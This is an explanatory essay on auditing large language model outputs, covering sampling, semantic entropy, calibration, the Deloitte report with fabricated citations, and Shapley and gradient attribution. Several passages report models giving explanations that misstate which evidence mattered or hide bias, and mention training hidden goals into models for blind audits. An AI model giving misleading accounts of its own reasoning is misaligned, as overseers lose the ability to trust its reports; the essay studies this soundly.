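# Auditing and explaining large language model outputs: methods, evidence and limits

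## How a language model produces an answer, and why the answer is hard to explain

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of writing, after which it can answer questions, summarise documents, write code or estimate next year's inflation. Auditing its outputs means gathering evidence on whether they are right, what caused them and how stable they are. Explaining an output is the part of auditing that deals with causes.

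### From question to answer

When a user asks a language model "Will inflation fall next year?", a small program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, perhaps six in this case. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run.

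The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list that one layer computes for one token is called an activation. The layer computes it using weights, which are numbers that developers set through training and that stay fixed while the model answers. In *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau described training as a process that strengthens the network's connections when its output is right and weakens them when it is wrong, billions of times. The training text contains little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff, so a model with a cutoff in 2025 has no record in its weights of a price index that appeared in 2026. Such a figure can reach the model only through the prompt or a search tool.

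Nearly all current models are transformers, which use a step called attention to move information between positions in the text. Attention compares a position with itself and every earlier one, converts the match scores into shares that sum to one, and averages the contents of those positions, weighted by their shares. Hydari and Iqbal work through an example with the three-token request "refund order please", in which the last position takes 30.9 percent of its mix from "refund", 44.0 percent from "order" and 25.1 percent from itself. After many layers of this, the activation at the last position can carry information from the whole question.

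Suppose the model has already written "Inflation will probably". To get the next token it multiplies the last activation by a further set of weights, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal use a toy activation of only two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5. A candidate token whose own weights are 2.0 and 1.0 then scores 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5, and their other three candidates score 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Attach those four scores here to "fall", "rise", "stay" and "vanish". A formula called softmax converts them into probabilities:

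p(fall) = exp(2.5/T) / (exp(2.5/T) + exp(1.35/T) + exp(1.0/T) + exp(−1.0/T))

T is the sampling temperature, a setting outside the network that doesn't change the scores. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it across more tokens.

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fall | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
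| rise | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| stay | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| vanish | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a draw below 0.637 gives "fall", a draw from 0.637 up to 0.839 gives "rise", and so on. At temperature 0, most software skips the draw and takes the top-scoring token. Either way, the software appends the token to the text and runs the calculation again for the next one. If the draw gave "rise", everything that follows continues a sentence about rising inflation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a twenty-token continuation can take up to 50,000²⁰ forms, or about 9.5 × 10⁹³.

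Many recent models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. The same token-by-token loop generates both. Two runs may therefore contain quite different reasoning only because the model sampled different tokens, and Hydari and Iqbal warn against taking this variation as a sign that the network searched through several lines of argument.

The 0.637 in the table is the probability that the next token is "fall", given the text so far. It is not an estimate of the chance that inflation will fall. A model could put 0.9 on the token "fall" and then go on to write that a rise is equally likely.

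### Correctness, cause and recurrence

A reader of the sentence "Inflation will probably fall, because energy prices are declining" can ask whether it is correct, what produced it, and whether the model would write it again. Price statistics can be used to check whether it is correct. The prompt, the weights and the random draws produced it. Perhaps the word "fall" in the question raised that word's score in the answer, and a user who had asked whether inflation would rise would have got the opposite forecast. The model may write the sentence on some runs and not on others. In the toy example at temperature 1, about 64 runs in 100 continue with "fall".

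Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others. At temperature zero, the toy model writes "fall" in every run, and it would do so even just before a price shock. A correct forecast may rest on a bad reason, since inflation can fall while energy prices rise. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can also give a wrong answer with an accurate explanation of how it produced that answer. An auditor who traced the forecast to the wording of the question would know what caused it but still not know what inflation will do.

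Whether an answer recurs also depends on what counts as the same answer. Two replies can differ in every sentence and still give the same forecast, while a small change in wording can change the result. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, a database query selects either active records or both active and pending ones. The two versions differ by a few characters, but an analyst who ran them would be counting different things.

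### Faithful and plausible explanations

Users who want to know why a model gave an answer often ask the model itself, which generates a fluent reply. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, from whether it is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that produced the output.

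Explanations can meet the first standard but fail the second. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) had one model rewrite the questions put to another, changing one concept at a time, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each concept influenced the answers. Some explanations were misleading about which evidence had mattered on medical questions, and some hid the influence of bias on a social bias task. One reason to expect such failures is that a model generates its explanation by the same token loop as its answer, and Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that this loop has no access to information about how the prediction came about.

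Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. For example, a system could highlight random content words in the input when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, catch more errors and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

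Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg thought perfect faithfulness was unattainable because any explanation simplifies what it explains, so they proposed measuring faithfulness by degree. By that measure, models' explanations of their own behavior have some value. In the experiments of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), predictor models guessed how another model would behave, with and without that model's explanations. The explanations improved the guesses for every model studied and, for the best of them, corrected roughly a third of the wrong guesses. These results describe explanations on average, so a user still cannot tell how good any single explanation is.

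### Black-box and white-box methods

A black-box method uses only prompts and outputs, while a white-box method also uses the model's weights or activations. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) makes the same distinction, but usage varies. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access and adds a grey-box category for a company that runs someone else's model and has the logs but not the weights.

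The choice of method depends heavily on who is evaluating the model. A developer's own staff can inspect everything. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators had only black-box access as of December 2025, but anyone with enough computing power can apply white-box methods to models with published weights.

### Sources of difficulty

Access to a model's weights does not by itself explain its answers, because the computation is spread over so many weights. Qwen3-235B, whose weights are published, has about 235 billion. Bau told Mounk that recording a handful of neurons in a mouse can take five years, whereas a computer scientist can record billions of signals from an artificial network within minutes but then has to make sense of them. Studying single neurons is of limited help. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) explains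 that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers look instead for features, which are directions in activation space that stand for recognisable concepts. Even then, Bau distinguishes the information a network contains from the information it uses. An activation might encode last year's inflation rate without that figure affecting the forecast.

A second obstacle is that companies disclose less and less about the text they train models on, a trend that *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) attributes to competition. Suppose an economist tests a model with a 2024 training cutoff by having it "forecast" inflation in 2022. The training text very probably included the outcome, so a good score may reflect memory (economists call the resulting error lookahead bias). The economist cannot check whether the outcome was included without access to the text.

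Random sampling makes a model's answers vary by design, but they can still vary when it is turned off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with sampling off (temperature zero) and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

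The cause was the load on the server. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The resulting tiny change in the scores can swap two tokens that are nearly tied. When the engineers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical. The rewritten software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a separate trial with a smaller model.

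Different hardware or a new software version can also change the numbers a model computes, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that the probabilities may change even when the model chooses the same token, so comparing finished texts understates the variation.

Providers also change their products. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how the same weights can behave differently after the company adds a search tool, relaxes a filter or sends some users' requests to another model at certain times of day. An economist who uses a model to rate occupations in March and repeats the exercise in October under the same product name may be using a different system. If the provider has retired the March model by then and never published its weights, no outsider can repeat the first run.

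Reading a model's chain of thought may not overcome these obstacles, because users may see only part of it or none, and the text can mislead. Bau told Mounk that models switch between English, Chinese and other languages in their reasoning if developers do not train them to make it readable. He also said that safety training, which teaches models to keep offensive or biased statements out of their text, can remove signs of bias from the written reasoning without removing the bias from the computation. He still thought the text was worth auditing as an incomplete record.

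Forecasts are especially hard to check. A firm that sets wages based on the forecast "inflation will probably fall" has to act before anyone can know whether it is true. Even afterwards, a single outcome is little evidence of how reliable the forecaster is. If a forecast gave a fall in inflation a 64 percent chance, a rise does not refute it. It takes many forecasts with known outcomes to show whether events given a 64 percent chance happen about 64 percent of the time.

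### Which evidence answers which question

Asking a model the same question many times shows how often an answer recurs, and tracing the answer's sources gives evidence about whether it is correct. The easiest way to test what caused an answer is to change one part of the prompt and keep the rest fixed, which anyone with black-box access can do. Other experiments alter or cut the chain of thought to test whether the answer depends on it. Researchers with white-box access can change the model's activations directly and observe the output, or translate the activations into readable sentences.

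These methods usually can't be checked against a known correct answer. Some research groups make this check possible by training a hidden habit or goal into a model and letting auditors search for it without being told what it is. In economics, replication studies test whether results recur by comparing how different models and prompts rate the extent to which AI could perform an occupation's tasks. Backtests, which run a forecasting method on past dates, and live forecasts both measure correctness, but only live forecasts rule out that the model had already read the result.

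## Checking answers by asking again and by tracing their sources

Anyone with a chat window can check a model's answer by asking the same question several times or by looking up the documents it cites. Auditors treat an answer that stays the same as a clue that it is correct. Reading the cited documents tests correctness more directly but takes longer.

### Semantic entropy

Suppose an economist asks a model ten times, in separate conversations and with sampling on, what a country's unemployment rate was in March. The replies will probably differ in wording, and a simple text comparison would treat "4.1 percent" and "It stood at 4.1% that month" as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed measuring disagreement in meaning instead. They wanted to detect what they call confabulations, answers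 that are wrong and arbitrary, so that another run may well give a different one.

The auditor first samples several answers. A language model then compares them and puts two answers in the same group if each follows from the other. The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the answers that fall in group c. If six of the ten replies give 4.1 percent, three give 4.3 and one gives 3.9, then

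H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

The unit is the nat, which is used with natural logarithms. Ten replies that each gave a different rate would produce a value of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the highest possible for ten replies.

The grouping step affects the result. If one of the six replies had been "about 4 percent", a strict comparison would put it in its own group, because "4.1" does not follow from "about 4". The split would then be 5, 3, 1 and 1, and H would rise to 1.17, although the economist might not care about the difference. The sampling temperature also affects the result. For the toy model in the previous section, the entropy of the next token is 0.48 at temperature 0.5 and 1.24 at temperature 2. An auditor who picks a cutoff for suspicious answers at one temperature can't reuse it at another.

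*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical review, reports that in the original study semantic entropy detected errors better than measures based on token probabilities, both on factual questions and on longer texts. Answering only when the samples agreed could also raise overall accuracy. The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier.

Suppose all ten replies give 4.1 percent but the correct rate is 4.4. The replies form one group with a share of 1, so H = −1 × ln 1 = 0, the same as for ten correct replies. Such an error could easily occur with economic data. A statistics office publishes a first estimate, newspapers repeat it, and the later revision gets much less coverage, so the training text mostly contains the old figure. Farquhar and colleagues described confabulations as only a subset of hallucinations, and an error that the model repeats consistently falls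 outside that subset.

Ten matching replies do not show that the model always gives that answer. If it gives a different answer in a tenth of runs, the chance that the different answer will not appear in ten runs is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

Sorting answers by meaning can take many comparisons, since ten answers make 45 pairs. One module of *SelfCheck-Eval*, a newer detector, counts words instead. It pools the samples with the answer under test and treats rare words as suspicious. In a pool of 160 words with a vocabulary of 40, a word that occurs n times gets the probability (n + 1)/(160 + 40), which includes a standard correction for small counts. A figure that occurs nine times gets 0.05 and one that occurs once gets 0.01. Each word's score is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the common figure scores 3.0 and the rare one 4.6. This method takes little computation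 and is easy to inspect, but it will miss a wrong figure that every sample repeats.

### Taking a vote

Auditors can also ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer, a method researchers call self-consistency. It works if the model is right more often than it is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the runs are independent. If the model is right 60 percent of the time, the majority answer from five runs will be right 68 percent of the time. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, voting lowers that to 32 percent.

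Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested voting over five answers on 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 78 to 90 percent and Gemini-3-flash's from 81 to 86, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 78 to 74.3. These numbers are weak evidence. Accuracy on 100 problems should be a whole-number percentage, so some of Claude's results are probably missing. A score of 78 percent also looks low for such models on school problems, given that DeepSeek-v3.2 reached 98. Mehta extracted the answers with a program that took the last number in the reply when it found nothing better, so some of the errors may be the program's.

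### Stated confidence

A model can also output a confidence level with its answer, for example "I am 90 percent confident that the rate was 4.1 percent". The confidence level is sampled text like the rest of the reply, so an auditor has to test it on questions with known answers. The model is calibrated if about 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right, and likewise at other levels.

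Suppose an auditor asks 100 questions with known answers. The model states 90 percent confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75 percent. It states 60 percent confidence on the other 40 and gets 26 right, which is 65 percent. The gaps are 15 points and 5 points. Their average, weighted by the number of answers, is the expected calibration error:

0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points

Stated confidence can have a low calibration error without being useful. The model got 71 of the 100 questions right, so it would have been perfectly calibrated if it had assigned 71 percent confidence to every answer. But the auditor could not have used those identical scores to decide which answers to check first.

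The share of matching replies can also serve as a measure of confidence, and it needs the same test. Calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another. For example, a model could be well calibrated on capital cities but far too confident about last month's unemployment rate. According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, one common explanation for confabulation is that training rewards fluent answers more than admitting ignorance.

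### Checking a citation

When an answer cites a document, an auditor can check whether the document exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and whether the model used it. The auditor can usually find out whether it exists by searching a library catalogue or the publisher's site. A working link isn't sufficient evidence, because it may lead to a different document. Someone has to read the document to find out whether it supports the sentence, since a real article may argue the opposite.

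It is harder to tell whether the model used the document it cites. A model can write a claim from what it learned in training and attach a reference afterwards. Some systems search first and put the documents they find into the prompt, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. The auditor then knows which documents the model received, but not which of them affected the answer.

Occasionally a link's web address shows where the link came from. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors* relays The Guardian's finding that one reference in a consultant's report on merging universities had ChatGPT metadata in its web address, so the link had come from the chatbot. The metadata does not show whether any person or model had read the linked document.

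### The Deloitte report on welfare penalties

The same consultancy, Deloitte, had already run into trouble over a report for Australia's employment department. The department hired it in December 2024, for about A$440,000, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system of automated penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025.

Three days earlier, a department official had sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems. Nine were broken links, and none concerned whether a cited work existed. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released the list under freedom-of-information law.

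Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that after publication. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, describes how he came across a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford that he had never heard of and that lay outside her field. Rudge found up to 20 errors, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, an Associated Press story, and alerted the media. In August the Australian Financial Review sent two sets of questions, which included these errors:

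| Citation in the July report | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Book by Crawford on the welfare agency Centrelink | No such book exists |
| Article by Carolyn Adams, 2012 | The article does not appear to exist |
| Article by Terry Carney, 2024 | The journal issue has an article by Carney under another title |
| Words of "Justice Davis" in the *Amato* case, paragraphs 25 and 26 | The judge is called Davies, and her orders contain neither the words nor those paragraphs |
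| Case number for *Amato*, in three places | The number belongs to a migration case |

Deloitte had cited the Crawford book in six footnotes, each with exact page numbers. *Amato* was a leading case on "robo-debt", an earlier automated welfare debt scheme. Rudge thought the invented quotation was more serious than the invented books because it misstated the law to the government.

Deloitte explained the cause in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. At the end of the project, its staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool built on OpenAI models, to shorten a summary of *Amato* and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, they pasted in the full source list, the draft citations and an instruction to follow a style guide. By this account, the tools returned wrong citations even though staff had given them the full source list.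 Deloitte said its staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, its chief executive apologised in a letter and conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

Deloitte's disclosure was partial and late. In its first reply, on 22 August, it told the employment department that the errors affected only footnotes and the reference list, and did not mention AI. It then told the finance department that the employment department knew the cause. On 8 September the employment department objected in a letter that nobody at Deloitte had ever told it AI was the cause, and asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back. The letter is in a second release by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). According to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), Deloitte later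 admitted that it had not owned up to the department at first. A department spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that the firm had refunded more than A$97,000, about 22 percent of the contract.

The revised report of 26 September mentioned AI, but for a different purpose. Deloitte's list of changes refers to a tool for analysing computer code, which the department had approved and hosted. In *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund*, Jacobs blamed this tool for the false references, which contradicts Deloitte's letter. Jacobs also reported that the reference list had shrunk from 141 works to 127, although the department spoke of a small number of corrections.

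The first release also contains a line-by-line check of the footnotes by an unnamed checker, who marked about a third of the final report's some 140 entries "Review required". Many of the problems were small, such as a misspelt name or a wrong year, so this share does not measure how many sources were invented. The checker could not find the cited work in nearly half of the marked entries, but at least one of those works, *Amato*, is a real case. The checker was also inconsistent, flagging a wrong Commonwealth Ombudsman report number in some footnotes but passing it in others.

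Deloitte's corrections show that a citation can refer to a real work and still reveal little about where a claim came from. The firm replaced the Crawford book in all six footnotes with the same real chapter by Crawford and two co-authors. It replaced the Adams article, supposedly about social security, with one about the office of the Australian Information Commissioner. If Deloitte found these works only after the errors came to light, the original sentences cannot have come from them. Rudge said the firm had used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy", citing it without reading it.

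Deloitte maintained that the corrections left its findings and recommendations unchanged. Rudge replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on such a foundation. Checking the citations can't settle that dispute, because the review also relied on an analysis of the system's code, which someone would have to check separately. In December 2025 the finance department was still reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The web page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections to the report on 3 February 2026.

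### Why the model named that book

None of this explains why the tool came up with that particular title. According to the journalist's first set of questions, Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles and a real book called *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*. It is plausible that the model blended them, but that would need a test, and running the same prompt again would only show whether the error recurs.

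*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation of a single output as a simpler function that matches the model's behaviour on inputs close to the original. Finding such a function requires outputs for slightly different inputs. Here, an auditor would have to repeat the citation task with, for example, Crawford's name removed or another publisher in the draft footnote, and see whether the title changed.

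## Changing the prompt to find what drove an answer, and what can be proved about it

An auditor who had the prompt behind Deloitte's invented Crawford title could delete the draft citations from it, run it several more times and see whether the title still appeared. Attribution methods turn such comparisons into a score for each part of the prompt, called a feature attribution. Here "feature" means a part of the input, such as a word, passage or fact, not a direction in activation space.

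### Removing one fact at a time

Suppose an economist asks a model to forecast next year's inflation and puts three facts in the prompt: the central bank's interest rate, last year's economic growth and current inflation. The forecast is 5.0 percent. To find out what drove it, the economist runs the prompt with every combination of the facts and gets these invented results:

| Facts in the prompt | Forecast (percent) |
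|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Rate | 3.0 |
| Growth | 2.5 |
| Inflation | 3.5 |
| Rate and growth | 4.0 |
| Rate and inflation | 4.0 |
| Growth and inflation | 4.5 |
| All three | 5.0 |

The method that requires the least computation, leave-one-out, deletes one fact and keeps the others. Without the interest rate, the forecast drops from 5.0 to 4.5, so the interest rate scores 0.5. Growth and inflation score 1.0 each. The scores add up to 2.5, although the three facts together raised the forecast by 3.0.

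The gap can be much wider. If two newspaper articles in a prompt report the same price figure, deleting either one doesn't change the forecast, so both score zero even if the forecast depends entirely on that figure. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, describe the opposite case, where an effect appears only when two inputs are both present. Deleting either input removes the whole effect, so each gets full credit and the scores add up to twice the effect.

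### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members. SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods, applies his rule to the inputs of a model:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here φ(i) is the share of fact i, n is the number of facts, and v(S) is the forecast when the prompt contains the set of facts S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out fact i. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the facts in which exactly the facts in S come before fact i.

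Three facts have six orderings. The interest rate comes first in two of them and raises the forecast by 1.0, from 2.0 to 3.0. It follows growth alone in one ordering and adds 1.5, follows inflation alone in another and adds 0.5, and comes last in two, adding 0.5 each time:

φ(rate) = (2 × 1.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.5) / 6 ≈ 0.83

| Fact | Leave-one-out score | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.5 | 0.83 |
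| Growth | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| Inflation | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| Total | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The Shapley shares add up to the full 3.0, but the two methods score growth differently. Leave-one-out gives it the same score as inflation, and Shapley's rule gives it the same score as the interest rate. Both calculations are correct. Leave-one-out measures how this forecast changes when one fact is missing, while a Shapley share averages a fact's effect over many prompts that the economist would never send.

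The rule is appealing because no other rule meets a short list of conditions, as *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves. These conditions include that the shares add up to the total effect and that facts with the same effect in every combination get equal shares. But they don't specify what "removing" a fact means. The economist deleted the sentence about the interest rate, but could have written "interest rate: unknown" instead, which might have changed the forecasts in the four prompts that leave the rate out. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) list this choice among SHAP's open problems in their survey *Towards Transparent AI*.

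Shapley's rule also divides the effect only among the inputs that someone lists. Suppose all eight prompts contained the date March 2022, and deleting it would raise every forecast by 1.0. The date gets no share because no comparison removed it. Deleting it from all eight prompts would leave the differences between the forecasts unchanged, and so the three shares too. The date gets its share, −1.0, only if the economist lists it as a fourth input. Omitting it could be a serious problem in forecasting, because a date may help a model recall what happened next. The section on backtests describes experiments that change only the date. The calculation also leaves out any instructions that a provider adds to the prompt without showing them to the user.

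### Cost and random sampling

With n inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations: 8 for three facts, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which uses Shapley values to break down the risk ratings that language models give to financial texts, lists the computation this requires as a notable limitation.

Naudot and colleagues tested a version that needs fewer prompts on GPT-4.1-mini, which had to name a disease from a list of symptoms. They tried combinations only within a window of three neighbouring symptoms and kept the rest of the prompt fixed. For ten symptoms, that takes about 64 prompts instead of 1,024. The results matched the full Shapley calculation more consistently than leave-one-out did, but the shares may not add up to the total, and two symptoms with identical roles can get different shares. Because the comparison was with another Shapley calculation,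 the test shows how good the shortcut is but not whether the shares describe the model well.

*MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation needed to calculate Shapley values for answers built on retrieved documents. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each document supports each point, and a formula turns the ratings into Shapley values. On one dataset, KernelSHAP, a standard method that samples combinations, needed four times as many tokens as MaxShapley to match the full calculation equally closely. But a document can support a point that the model had already learned in training, so a high score does not show that the document affected the answer.

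Random sampling can also make the shares add up to the wrong total. The forecast for rate and growth, 4.0, is used three times, with a weight of one sixth in the rate's share, one sixth in growth's and minus one third in inflation's. These terms cancel only if the forecast is the same each time. If the model is run afresh for each use and gives 4.3 once and 4.0 twice, the shares can add up to 3.05. Naudot and colleagues suggest running each combination once and reusing the result, but warn that this can make the model look less random than it is. Averaging several runs per combination reduces the noise but multiplies the number of runs needed.

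### Gradients and attention weights

With white-box access, an auditor can use methods that need less computation. A gradient measures how fast an output score changes when the numbers that represent a token change slightly, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every token. The gradient can miss an input whose effect has levelled off. Suppose an output rises one for one with an input until the input reaches 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 1 lower if the input were zero. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the path from a baseline, here zero, to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the distance. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The score depends on the baseline, and there is no obvious baseline for a word.

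*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) criticizes both gradient and removal methods. Gradients describe the response to tiny changes, whereas people usually want to know what would happen if they deleted or replaced a whole word. Removal methods make that larger change, but they give the model text with gaps, unlike the text it learned from.

Attention weights are the shares in attention's mix, such as the 44.0 percent for "order" in the earlier example "refund order please". That share does not necessarily mean that "order" accounts for 44 percent of the answer. Researchers have argued about such readings since at least 2019, and *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, an anonymous position paper, still describes their faithfulness as unclear. Sceptics point out that a large share of a position whose numbers are close to zero adds almost nothing, that later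 layers can discard what an earlier one mixed in, and that quite different weights may lead to the same answer. Defenders reply that the weights are part of the computation, and that finding other weights that would have worked does not show that the original ones had no effect. An auditor can test whether the highlighted words matter in a particular case by changing them.

### The impossibility theorems

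People who look at an attribution score usually want to know what the model would do if the input were different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of scores cannot guarantee an answer. The class covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over a baseline, a set of comparison inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's effect.

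The theorem assumes that the input can take a range of values around its actual value, and that part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough for a model to behave one way near the actual input and almost any way further away. Ordinary neural networks are this flexible, but purely linear models are not.

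An example with one input shows why the scores fail. Suppose two models forecast inflation from the interest rate alone, and both forecast 3.0 percent at a rate of 5 percent. If the rate rises to 5.5, the first model's forecast rises to 3.1 and the second's falls to 2.9. The baseline consists of rates of 0 and 10 percent, where both models forecast 2.0. Completeness forces the score to be 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0 for both, so a reader can't tell from the score alone whether a higher rate would raise or lower the forecast. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any number of inputs and any two kinds of local behaviour.

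They express the conclusion in terms of a rule that looks at the score and decides, for example, whether the model responds to a small change in the input. The rule's sensitivity is the lowest probability with which it detects a response, taken over all models that do respond. Its specificity is the lowest probability with which it correctly reports no response, taken over all models that do not. The theorem says

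sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip already reaches 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. So in practice, a positive score does not mean that raising the input would raise the output, nor does a zero score mean that the model ignores the input.

This is a worst-case result, so the scores might still work on the models people build. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tables of data and three image collections. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, as did LIME, which fits the kind of simple local function that Atakishiyev and colleagues describe. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

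None of these networks was a language model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) provides some evidence from inside one. It compares SHAP scores for 116 features (directions in activation space) with the effects of altering those features. The scores correlated with the size of the effect at 0.26 to 0.28, but did not correlate significantly with the direction of the effect. The theorem also concerns inputs with more than a few possible values. A fact in a prompt has only two settings, present or absent, and leave-one-out directly measures the effect of switching between them.

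### Questions that stay answerable

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion through a different argument in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They count an explanation as informative only if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the output. If a model is known to be linear, its gradient at one point gives its slope everywhere. If the model may also have tiny, steep ripples, the gradient describes only the ripple at that point. SHAP scores give little information about decision trees in general but are informative about shallow ones. These proofs concern tables of numbers. They suggest that a developer should report more than a single score, such as evidence that the explanation holds across a neighbourhood of similar inputs.

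Scoring inputs in groups may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions if some inputs are correlated, and that scores for groups can succeed. The economist might therefore delete growth and inflation together.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a narrow question and running the model repeatedly until that question is answered. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input, and an auditor wants to know whether changing one input by up to 5 percent can change the output by at least 1 percent. Their formula gives each random trial a 2 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 40 percent chance of finding such an effect, so five trials have a 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92 percent chance. Checking ten inputs jointly takes roughly 20,000 trials. Nobody has a comparable limit on how fast a language model's output can change, and the word "not" can reverse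 an answer. The guarantee therefore does not apply to language models, but an auditor can still ask a narrow question and run the trials.

### Counterfactual tests

A counterfactual test changes one fact in the prompt, keeps the rest the same and compares the new answer with what the explanation predicts. Suppose a model gives a forecast of 5.0 percent, with an explanation that the forecast depended on current inflation and not on the interest rate. The auditor changes the interest rate from 4 to 6 percent and runs each version of the prompt ten times. If the average forecast falls to 4.2 percent, and runs of the same prompt differ by only about 0.1 percentage points, the explanation has left out a factor.

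If the forecast doesn't move, the explanation has passed one test, but a rate of 8 percent might still have changed the answer. The edited prompt also has to make sense. An interest rate of 40 percent beside inflation of 1 percent could change the forecast because it looks like a typing error. Matton's experiments on medical questions and social bias, described earlier, used counterfactual tests on whole concepts. Researchers also use counterfactual tests to rank auditing tools, as the section on blind trials explains.

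An attribution method makes a simpler prediction, namely that the words it ranks highly matter more than other words. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, test this by keeping the top fifth of the words and removing the rest. They illustrate it with the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", in which attention picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". The model's score for "positive" is 0.78 for the full review, 0.50 for an empty one and 0.72 for the two words alone, so the two words preserve

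(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79

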